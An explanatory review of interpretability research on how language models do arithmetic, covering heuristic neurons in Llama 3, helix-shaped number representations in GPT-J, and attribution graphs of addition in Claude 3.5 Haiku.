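To find where the answer first appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer and position to pick it out of 1,000 possible answers. In Llama 3 8B, the probes succeeded only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 of 32 on. The circuit has almost no attention heads in those layers, so the MLPs in the second half of the model must write the answer.

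Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that the answer emerges gradually in the same model. Their probe passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29.

An MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons, which makes it possible to study them one at a time. If neuron $n$ has activation $h_n$ and adds the fixed vector $v_n$ to the residual stream, and $u_c$ is the unembedding vector for answer $c$, then the neuron's direct contribution to that answer's logit is approximately

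$$h_n\,(v_n \cdot u_c).$$

The activation depends on the prompt, but the product $v_n \cdot u_c$ does not. A neuron therefore always favours the same answers, and the prompt determines only how strongly it does so. (In the Llama models an activation can also be negative, which reverses the effect.)

Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons, ranked them by average effect, and found that very few had a large effect. The circuit still had high faithfulness when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each late layer, about 1.5% of that layer's neurons, and replaced the others with their average activations. Over 16 layers, that is 3,200 of more than 200,000 neurons for each operation.

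The top neurons differ between operations, so Nikankin and colleagues treated each operation as a separate circuit at this level. The circuits still overlap considerably. On average, 54% of the neurons on any two operations' combined lists were on both. With lists of equal length, this means that about 70% of the neurons on one list are also on the other.

### What the neurons respond to

Next, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation on a grid with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids showed recognisable patterns, such as stripes, bands and blocks. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180. It also raises the logits of numbers in that range, so for "226 − 68 =" it boosts 158 along with about thirty other numbers.

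Neurons with different patterns can narrow this down. The table adds three rules of the kinds Nikankin and colleagues found. It gives each rule one point, although real neurons contribute unequal amounts.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
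| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all four. The rules don't have to apply in a particular order, because the model adds their contributions.

In GPT-2-XL, the slow waves also provide ranges and the fast waves provide remainders. Nikankin and colleagues regard those Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism, and some of the neurons they studied follow patterns with no obvious link to periods 2, 5 and 10. One subtraction neuron favours multiples of 8, including 192, 384 and 288. A multiplication neuron responds when either operand is a multiple of 13, and the ten numbers it favours most, such as 585, 936 and 637, are all multiples of 13. Since a product is a multiple of 13 whenever one of its factors is, this neuron can detect a property of the answer without multiplying.

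Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to a combination of both operands and raises the logits of the corresponding answers, as the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 does. An indirect heuristic responds to one operand and seems to provide information to later layers. For example, a neuron in layer 16 responds to subtractions whose second operand ends in 8. The numbers whose logits it raises most, such as 369, 271 and 761, have no visible connection to the answers. It would be active for 226 − 68, but could help produce 158 only through other neurons.

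### Sorting neurons into types

After looking through many grids by hand, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of heuristic:

- Range: an operand or the result lies in a certain interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Modulo: an operand or the result has a certain remainder after division by one of eleven numbers between 2 and 15.
- Pattern: an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens place.
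- Identical operands: the two operands are equal. In subtraction, such neurons favour 0.
- Multi-result: the neuron favours two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. This type applies only to division.

A program then compared every neuron with every version of every heuristic. For a heuristic that fits $k$ prompts, the program took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron was most active. If at least 60% of them fit the heuristic, the neuron received that label. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplied the activation on each prompt by the neuron's logit for the right answer, so a neuron had to be active on the right prompts and favour their answers to receive the label.

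For subtraction with operands from 0 to 300, 4,216 prompts have an answer between 150 and 180. A neuron receives this label if at least 2,530 of the 4,216 prompts that activate it most strongly have answers in that range. Prompts with such answers make up 9% of all subtractions with non-negative answers, so a neuron is very unlikely to meet this threshold by chance.

In Llama 3 8B, the program labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation and gave many of them several labels. For instance, an addition neuron in layer 31 that activates most strongly for numbers from 250 to 259 is labelled as two range heuristics (240 to 270 and 250 to 300) and as a pattern heuristic for a 5 in the tens place.

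The 91% figure depends on the threshold, which Nikankin and colleagues chose by estimating the number of wrong labels by hand. A threshold of 0.6 is strict for narrow ranges but lenient for common properties. About half of prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron that ignores parity would still score about 0.5 for "the first operand is even". In multiplication, about three quarters of products are even, so the same neuron could score 0.75 for "the result is even" and pass the threshold.

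This may explain why Naganna and colleagues could label every multiplication neuron when they applied the same method to three Llama models. They used only neurons that matter in all three problem formats (digits, words and code). In Llama 3 8B, they could label 76% of the neurons for addition, 95% for subtraction and 55% for division. So the share of labelled neurons does not by itself show how much of the computation the heuristics explain.

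For addition in Llama 3 8B, Naganna and colleagues also counted 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 596 for its remainders and 387 for its ranges. Only about a fifth of all the labels concerned operands, compared with 44% in the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

### Removing the neurons

A label describes when a neuron is active, but the model might answer those prompts correctly without that neuron. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues took one heuristic at a time, such as an even first operand, and set the activations of all its neurons to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had answered correctly in an earlier test.

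Accuracy on the fitting prompts started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points when the heuristic's neurons were removed. For most heuristics, though not all, it fell less on the other prompts, so the labels do predict which prompts a neuron helps with. The model still usually answered the fitting prompts correctly without those neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons for this. Some neurons respond to only some of the prompts that fit their label, so the model didn't rely on them for the rest. Each prompt also fits several heuristics, so the others can make up for one that is removed. In the 226 − 68 example, removing the parity rule leaves 158 and 153 tied at three points, but 158 still wins if the model also has neurons for answers that end in 8.

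If heuristics compensate for one another, removing several at once should do more damage. In another experiment, Nikankin and colleagues therefore listed all the heuristics that fit each prompt's operands and correct answer, and removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose heuristics didn't fit the prompt. Removing the matching neurons lowered accuracy far more in all four models, and the difference was larger in the two Llama models than in Pythia and GPT-J.

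This is the strongest evidence for the bag of heuristics, because the labels and the prompt alone were enough to find neurons that the answer depends on. However, the test somewhat favours the hypothesis. The labels for direct heuristics already reflect how much a neuron raises the right answer's logit, so removing the best matches was bound to lower that logit. The size of the drop shows that the model has too little other support for the answer. It doesn't show that the neurons act independently, as the word "bag" suggests, or how each one becomes active for the right prompts.

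### Why some answers are wrong

Llama 3 8B gets 16% of the multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered two reasons why a bag of heuristics might fail. A prompt might fit too few heuristics, or the neurons that fit it might not raise the right answer's logit enough. They compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it got wrong.

On average, the failed prompts had more matching neurons than the successful ones, so the wrong answers didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. But when Nikankin and colleagues added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the right answer's logit, the total was slightly lower for the failed prompts. Some of the neurons that should have helped were only weakly active, or their fixed vectors did little to raise its logit.

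The evidence for this explanation is limited, since the difference was small and the sample had only 100 prompts. The comparison also leaves out the competing answers. A model chooses the number with the highest logit, so it can answer 168 instead of 158 either because the neurons raise the logit for 158 too little or because they raise the logit for 168 too much. Measuring the difference in logits between the right answer and its closest competitor would have tested the explanation more directly.

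A bag of heuristics can apparently become quite accurate, at least for numbers as small as those Nikankin and colleagues tested. In their results, Llama 3 70B seems to use the same kind of mechanism as Llama 3 8B, but it gets 99% of the multiplications right instead of 84%. This is some reason to doubt their suggestion that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to how models are trained and built.

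### How the heuristics develop during training

The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorised its training examples and later replaced the memorised answers with the Clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a language model also replaces one method with another during training. They examined Pythia 6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. They started at step 23,000 because it was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance.

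Some of the finished model's heuristic neurons already had the same labels at the step 23,000 checkpoint. The share rose gradually until the end of training, with no sudden jump like the one in grokking.

The earlier checkpoints also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their labels. To see how much these mattered, Nikankin and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness with all of a checkpoint's heuristic neurons, and then with only those that kept their labels in the final model. The neurons that kept their labels accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total effect.

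Neither result rules out a separate method working alongside the heuristics early in training. If there were one, the model should have been able to answer some prompts at that stage without its heuristic neurons. Nikankin and colleagues therefore repeated the removal experiment at every checkpoint, with 50 correctly answered prompts for each operation. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while removing random heuristic neurons lowered it much less. On their project page, they say this makes another mechanism based on an algorithm "unlikely".

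That conclusion holds only for the period they examined. Pythia had completed 16% of its training by step 23,000, and the experiment can't show how it produced its few correct answers before then. Pythia is also a weak model to generalise from, because even the finished version gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It might never have reached the point where a better method replaces the heuristics. Llama 3 8B is far more accurate, but Nikankin and colleagues had no comparable series of checkpoints for it.

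### Limits of the evidence

The types of heuristic come from patterns that people noticed in the grids, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may impose their own concepts on a model this way. About 9% of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B didn't fit any type, and their grids showed no clear pattern. These neurons might follow rules that people find hard to recognise, or do something other than apply a heuristic.

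A label may also fit a neuron without being the best description of it. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that some heuristic neurons belong to larger groups that each produce one digit of the answer. In Llama 3 8B, they found a neuron for even results in the units-digit group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds-digit group. They examined only a few neurons and call these findings preliminary.

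All four models read and write the numbers in these experiments as single tokens. Baeumel and colleagues also examined Google's Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. Just before it wrote the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer, many neurons responded to the hundreds digits of the operands and, for a few layers, to the tens digits, but none passed the researchers' threshold for responding to the units digits. This suggests that the computation is organised differently in models that write digit by digit, although Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether Gemma uses a bag of heuristics to produce each digit.

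Using only correctly answered prompts makes the circuit easier to find, but the circuit then describes how the model gets answers right. Its faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't show what Llama 3 8B does when it multiplies incorrectly, and the comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers only partly fills this gap.

Nikankin and colleagues also don't explain how the layers between the attention heads and layer 24 combine the two numbers. The attention heads deliver 226 and 68 separately. In layer 24, a neuron is active because their difference is between 150 and 180, and the experiments show that this neuron helps to produce 158.

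## How GPT-J places numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose an explanation of how two separate numbers at the end of the prompt become one sum, a step that Nikankin and colleagues did not explain. They argue that pretrained models store each number as a point on a helix, a curve shaped like a corkscrew, and add two numbers with a version of the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in their one-layer network.

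Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models did better with an instruction than with the bare sum, so the prompts for GPT-J and Pythia began with "Output ONLY a number." and those for Llama with "The following is a correct addition problem." GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They did most of their analysis on GPT-J because its simpler kind of MLP makes single neurons easier to interpret. GPT-J and Pythia had done far worse in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, which used larger operands and no instruction.

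### A line and four circles

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to about 360 and recorded the residual stream after layer 0, the first of its 28 layers. A Fourier transform of these activations showed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as in GPT-2-XL, along with many low-frequency components. The spike at period 2 appeared when they used 360 numbers but not 361. They call this sensitivity a limitation of the Fourier analysis and rely on later experiments to show that period 2 matters.

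Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked for the directions in which the number vectors vary most, known as principal components. Along the first component, the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost in order on a straight line. Their positions jump sharply at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. For this reason, they used only operands of one or two digits.

Their formula combines the line with the circles:

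$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

$B(a)$ lists the coordinates of the number $a$, and the matrix $C$ turns them into a vector in the residual stream. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, because the point goes round a circle and moves along a line as $a$ increases. Kantamneni and Tegmark used four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and call the result a generalized helix. They chose 100 because that wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. For the number 17, the nine coordinates are:

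| Part of the helix | Position of 17 | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 17 | 17 |
| Circle of period 2 | 0.5 of a turn | −1, 0 |
| Circle of period 5 | 0.4 of a turn | −0.81, 0.59 |
| Circle of period 10 | 0.7 of a turn | −0.31, −0.95 |
| Circle of period 100 | 0.17 of a turn | 0.48, 0.88 |

The line is there because circles are a poor basis for comparing sizes. As Subhash Kantamneni writes in a post about the paper, it isn't clear how a model could determine which of two numbers is greater using only Fourier features. For example, 5 and 95 share the same point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. On the circle of period 100 their points differ, but 95 is both 90 steps ahead of 5 and 10 steps behind it, and nothing on the circle marks where counting starts. On the line, 95 is further along than 5. A circle with a period of several hundred could also be used to compare sizes, because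 the numbers from 0 to 99 would take up only a short arc of it. The slow waves in GPT-2-XL may work this way.

### Patching in the fitted helix

A formula with nine coordinates may fit the activations well without capturing what the model uses. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum $a + b$ and fitted the helix to its activation at the position of $a$. They then ran a different sum, $a' + b$, and replaced the activation at the position of $a'$ with the fitted helix for $a$. If the helix captures what GPT-J uses, this replacement should raise the logit of the original answer, $a + b$.

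They compared the helix with the real activation for $a$ and with three other approximations of about the same size: the first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial in $a$ of degree nine. They then repeated the comparison on five other tasks. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's logit at the layer where that rise was largest.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial | Real activation |
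|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| $a$ divided by 5, whole part | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 74% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. The principal components are a demanding baseline in that no other nine directions preserve more of the variation in the activations, but the directions along which they vary most are not necessarily the ones that matter for addition.

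The line contributes little, as the circles still recover 82% without it. Part of the reason may be that the line and the circle of period 100 can partly replace each other, since a number and its sine on that circle have a correlation of −0.78 between 0 and 99.

The helix does worse than the principal components on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on the equation, and on division it does no better than the polynomial. The equation is the most surprising case. Its answer is $a$, so GPT-J only has to repeat the number, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has further structure that the helix doesn't capture. They are confident only that the model uses the helix for addition.

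Several controls support that narrower claim. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still did better than the principal components when its predictions for the other 20% were patched in. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit an arbitrary arrangement. A simpler helix, with the line and only the circle of period 100, was fitted to the numbers that don't end in 3. The remaining numbers landed roughly where they should when projected onto it, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing only the helix directions at the position of $a$ did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

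However, the table measures only how much the right answer's logit rises. A patch could raise the logits of many other answers too, so we can't tell from a rise of 7.21 how often GPT-J would switch to $a + b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran into this problem in a later experiment, where removing some neurons increased the right answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy.

Other researchers have found similar waves in more models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes built only from sine waves to read numbers from ordinary sentences on subjects such as cooking and medicine. Across six models from three families, the probes usually recovered more than 90% of the numbers, except in some first and last layers. In a small Llama model, probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary sentences, so a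 helix fitted only to sums may not describe numbers in other contexts as well. The number embeddings of at least one model, OLMo 2 32B, depart from the wave pattern, according to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025).

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four stages:

1. It represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own positions.
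2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a + b$, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, along with a few heads, read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

To add 17 and 25 on the circle of period 10, where 17 is at 0.7 of a turn and 25 is at 0.5, add the two positions. The sum is 1.2 turns, which is the same position as 0.2, where every number ending in 2 lies. On the circle of period 100, 0.17 and 0.25 add up to 0.42, the position of 42. For 60 + 70, the same circle gives 1.3 turns, which is also the position of 30. That is enough for a network that adds modulo 100, but GPT-J has to answer 130, so it also needs the line or some other information about size to distinguish 130 from 30.

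Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching experiment at the last token to check for a helix representing the sum. At some layers, patching in the nine-coordinate helix for $a + b$ worked better than patching in 27 principal components. They also found this helix in the other two models, though less clearly in Llama, and they consider this compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. They traced the individual components only in GPT-J.

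GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching the 20 most important ones had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. To find out what these heads do, Kantamneni and Tegmark used path patching, which changes a component's output only along a chosen route. This let them separate each head's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later layers.

Eleven of the heads attend to the two numbers and mostly affect later MLPs. Five, mainly in layers 24 to 26, attend to the last token and affect the logits directly. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the outputs of the eleven heads with fitted helices for $a$ and $b$, those of the five with a fitted helix for $a + b$, and those of the four mixed heads with all three helices. This kept almost 80% of the effect of the real outputs. When they treated the mixed heads as having only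 one of the other two roles, 70% remained. Only the mixed heads could help to build the helix for $a + b$, so the MLPs must build most of it.

Eleven MLP layers account for 95% of the effect of all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for $a + b$ fits the MLP outputs increasingly well, and these outputs act mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. This change is the basis for dividing the MLPs into those that build the helix and those that read it.

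### What the neurons read

An MLP's outputs don't show what it started from, so Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the neurons' preactivations, the inputs to each neuron's nonlinear function. GPT-J has almost 460,000 neurons, too many to patch one at a time, so they estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient. When they kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons, and set the rest to their average values, GPT-J could still answer 80% of the prompts.

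On a grid of $a$ against $b$, the preactivations of these neurons show regular stripes. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each neuron with straight-line terms and waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100:

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left( c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{Tt} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{Tt})\right)\right).$$

The numbers $c$ set the strength of each term, and the numbers $d$ shift the waves. Each neuron's fit has 27 adjustable numbers and covers a grid of 10,000 sums. When the researchers replaced the real preactivations with these fits, GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance. The formula also fits important neurons better than unimportant ones. It therefore accounts for most of what these neurons do for addition, though the loss of about a quarter is much larger than any that Nanda and colleagues saw when they replaced neurons with formulas in their small network.

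The fits change at layer 19 as well. In earlier layers, the strongest terms are waves in $a$ and in $b$. In later layers, they are waves in $a + b$, and the neurons have more direct effect on the logits. About 700 neurons produce 80% of the direct effect, and 84% of these lie after layer 18.

### Does GPT-J add the angles?

The fits and patching results suggest that GPT-J adds $a$ and $b$ in layers 14 to 18. A preactivation is a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream, so if the stream contains only a helix for $a$ and a helix for $b$, every preactivation is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$. A wave in $a + b$ can't take that form, because $\cos(\theta + \varphi)$ contains products of the two numbers' coordinates. Later neurons do follow waves in $a + b$, so an earlier nonlinear step must have combined the two numbers.

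Kantamneni and Tegmark don't show how those layers do it. They suppose that GPT-J uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but say they could not isolate this computation in the model. A Pizza network also produces waves in $a + b$, but without multiplying the two numbers' coordinates. A bag of heuristics could produce the same waves. If each of ten groups of neurons detects a different last digit of the result and writes the matching point on a circle, their combined output is a Fourier feature of period 10.

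Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the computation either, but the comparison is only partly fair. In the small network, Nanda and colleagues did find the products that the cosine identity requires, in nearly the right proportions. Kantamneni and Tegmark report no such measurement for GPT-J, and they did not run the tests that Zhong and colleagues had designed to tell Clock from Pizza. Feucht and colleagues list the helix study among those that focus on the geometry of representations without demonstrating how a model computes with it. That is a little harsh, since patching the helix of $a$ into another sum does push GPT-J towards the right new answer. This is causal evidence that GPT-J uses helices as inputs, but the evidence that it rotates one by the angle of the other is limited to good fits before and after that step.

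"Clock algorithm" is therefore a looser term here than it was for the small network. In GPT-J, it means the model goes from circles for the operands to circles for the sum, by a method nobody has yet worked out. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model might use the Clock together with other methods.

### Why not just add the sizes?

If GPT-J represents a number's size as a position on a line, it could in principle add two numbers by adding their positions, without trigonometry. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well this would work by fitting a line to the first 50 principal components of the number vectors after layer 0 and adding pairs of positions on it. For sums below 100, the result was closest to the right number less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

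The line's $R^2$ of 0.997 leaves 0.3% of the variance unexplained. Because the numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, this amounts to a typical error of about 1.6 for each number, while the sum has to be within 0.5 of the correct answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest, as Levy and Geva did for digit circles, that the circles guard against such errors. They call the test preliminary, and it shows only that this particular line is too noisy.

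GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Zhou and colleagues had found the same kind of error. A missed carry could also make an answer 10 too low, as in 17 + 25 = 32, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether such answers were more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference.

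"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" instead attributes the errors of 10 to the last stage, in which the later layers read the helix to produce the answer. In GPT-J's final logits, the strongest wave most often has period 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The logits also tend to decline as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common. But the paper rejects only one alternative. Answers would also be off by 10 if layers 14 to 18 built a helix for a number with the correct last digit but a slightly wrong size, even if the later layers read it perfectly.

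### Where Llama 3.1 8B differs

In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix works well at the position of the first operand. At the last token, the helix for $a + b$ recovers much less of the real activation's effect than it does in GPT-J or Pythia. Llama therefore provides the weakest evidence for the Clock algorithm, although it is the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method or additional ones, and note that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

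They suspect the cause is Llama's gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two different readings of the residual stream. They did not test this, and it isn't obvious why gating should lead a model away from the Clock algorithm, since the algorithm's trigonometric identities require products. Feucht and colleagues later identified neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that write the sum onto circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so a model may still use circles to add even if a single nine-coordinate helix fits it weakly.

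## How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the rough sum and the last digit separately

The studies of GPT-J and Llama 3 did not explain how a model computes a property of a sum from two separate operands. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed an explanation of this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released five months earlier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the method and the main analysis of addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows how Haiku uses the same components in other kinds of text.

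### Building an attribution graph

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers with more interpretable units, which they call features. The largest version has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active on an average token because its training penalised activity.

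To analyse a prompt, the researchers run Haiku on it, keep its attention patterns fixed, and put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, they add the difference back as an error term. On that prompt, this replacement model then produces exactly the same logits as Haiku. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. Feature $s$ contributes

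$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The researchers trace these contributions back from the answer, discard those with little influence on it, and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph.

The error terms limit what a graph can explain. The transcoder's reconstruction error for Haiku is 21.7%. An error term affects later features but has no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace its source. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the published examples from these successes. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model.

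### From 36 and 59 to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To see what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the results on a grid, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. The grid completely describes the feature's activity there for these sums. Labels based only on examples from ordinary text were less reliable. The team at first thought that one feature detected any sum ending in 5, but it was a feature for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

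In the graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit of the sum and another estimates its size:

| What the features respond to | Last-digit path | Rough-size path |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | It ends in 9 | It is near 57 |
| Both operands | They end in 6 and 9 | They are near 36 and near 60 |
| The sum | It ends in 5 | It is near 92 |

Besides the paths for the rough sum and the last digit, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a path of intermediate precision. All of these paths feed into features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of the answer. GPT-2-XL also combines approximate size with remainders.

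Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle row lookup-table features, because each one links a particular combination of operands to a property of the sum. They argue that such a step is necessary. A feature that reads the two operands directly has an input of the form $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$, and it is active only if this input is above a threshold. Suppose that a single feature detected every sum equal to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, but

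$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6.

A feature for one combination of digits avoids this problem. It could count one point if the first number ends in 6 and one point if the second ends in 9, and become active only at two points. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can then combine the outputs of the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and the other pairs whose sum ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to the addition table for one-digit numbers that many people memorize.

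However, the argument also applies to the transcoder. Its features are active only when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so it would need lookup-table features even if Haiku's neurons combined the numbers in some other way. The presence of these features in the graph is therefore weak evidence that Haiku has corresponding parts, and experiments on Haiku itself matter more.

### When a rough sum and a last digit are enough

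Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough-size path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95. If it only narrows the sum to between 84 and 97, then 85 and 95 both fit, and the last digit doesn't determine which is correct.

The tens digits of the operands are not precise enough for this. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties gives a sum between 80 and 98, which includes two numbers ending in 5: 85, as in 32 + 53, and 95. In written addition, the carry determines which is correct. Rounding each operand to the nearest ten doesn't work either, since 40 + 60 is 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105.

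Features centred on numbers such as 36 and 60 can be more precise. If they place the first operand between 34 and 38 and the second between 57 and 61, the sum is between 91 and 99, and only 95 ends in 5. When a model represents each operand to within 2, the errors add up to at most 4, so it doesn't need a carry. Larger errors can shift the answer by exactly 10, as they can in GPT-2-XL.

### Suppressing parts of the graph

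Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features in Haiku to the negative of their original values.

| Features reversed | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Operand ends in 6 | 98 |
| Operand ends in 9 | 91 |
| Operands end in 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Reversing the features for either operand's last digit suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left most of the rough-size path intact, including the features for a sum near 92. Haiku's answer was wrong in both cases but still in the nineties. When the researchers reversed the operands' rough-size features, the estimate of the sum weakened and the last-digit path was unaffected. This is good evidence that Haiku computes the rough sum and the last digit largely separately.

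The exact wrong answers are harder to interpret. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain only one of them. The model's answer without the 6 ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does, but it answered 91 without the 9, and 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

The method also makes strong effects more likely, because reversing a feature is a bigger change than removing it, and because Lindsey and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They add that some of the measured effects on other features match the graph automatically because of how the intervention works. They consider changes in the model's answers the most important evidence.

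### Beyond a single sum

An attribution graph describes only one prompt. To see whether the features work the same way in other sums, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the connection strengths between features that don't depend on the prompt. They included only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most connections made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. An 18-layer research model had the same general structure, though its patterns were less clear.

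Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last few layers. Many raise the logits of all the answers that fit their pattern, as heuristic neurons do in Llama 3. Ameisen and colleagues agree with much of Nikankin and colleagues' account, but prefer the term "Graph of Heuristics" because the simple rules about operands feed into more complex rules about the sum. They also found features that waves don't describe well, such as those for numbers that begin with 9 or 95.

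Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One such text is a table of astronomical measurements in which each observation lasts 38 or 39 minutes. One observation begins at minute 6, so the next number should be about 45. In another, a table of monthly costs, the amount rises from $26,880 to $35,820, which in thousands is roughly 26 + 9 = 35.

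The feature is also active in academic references. One reference cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the next token is the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph for this prompt contains five features that also appear in the graphs for ordinary sums. They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

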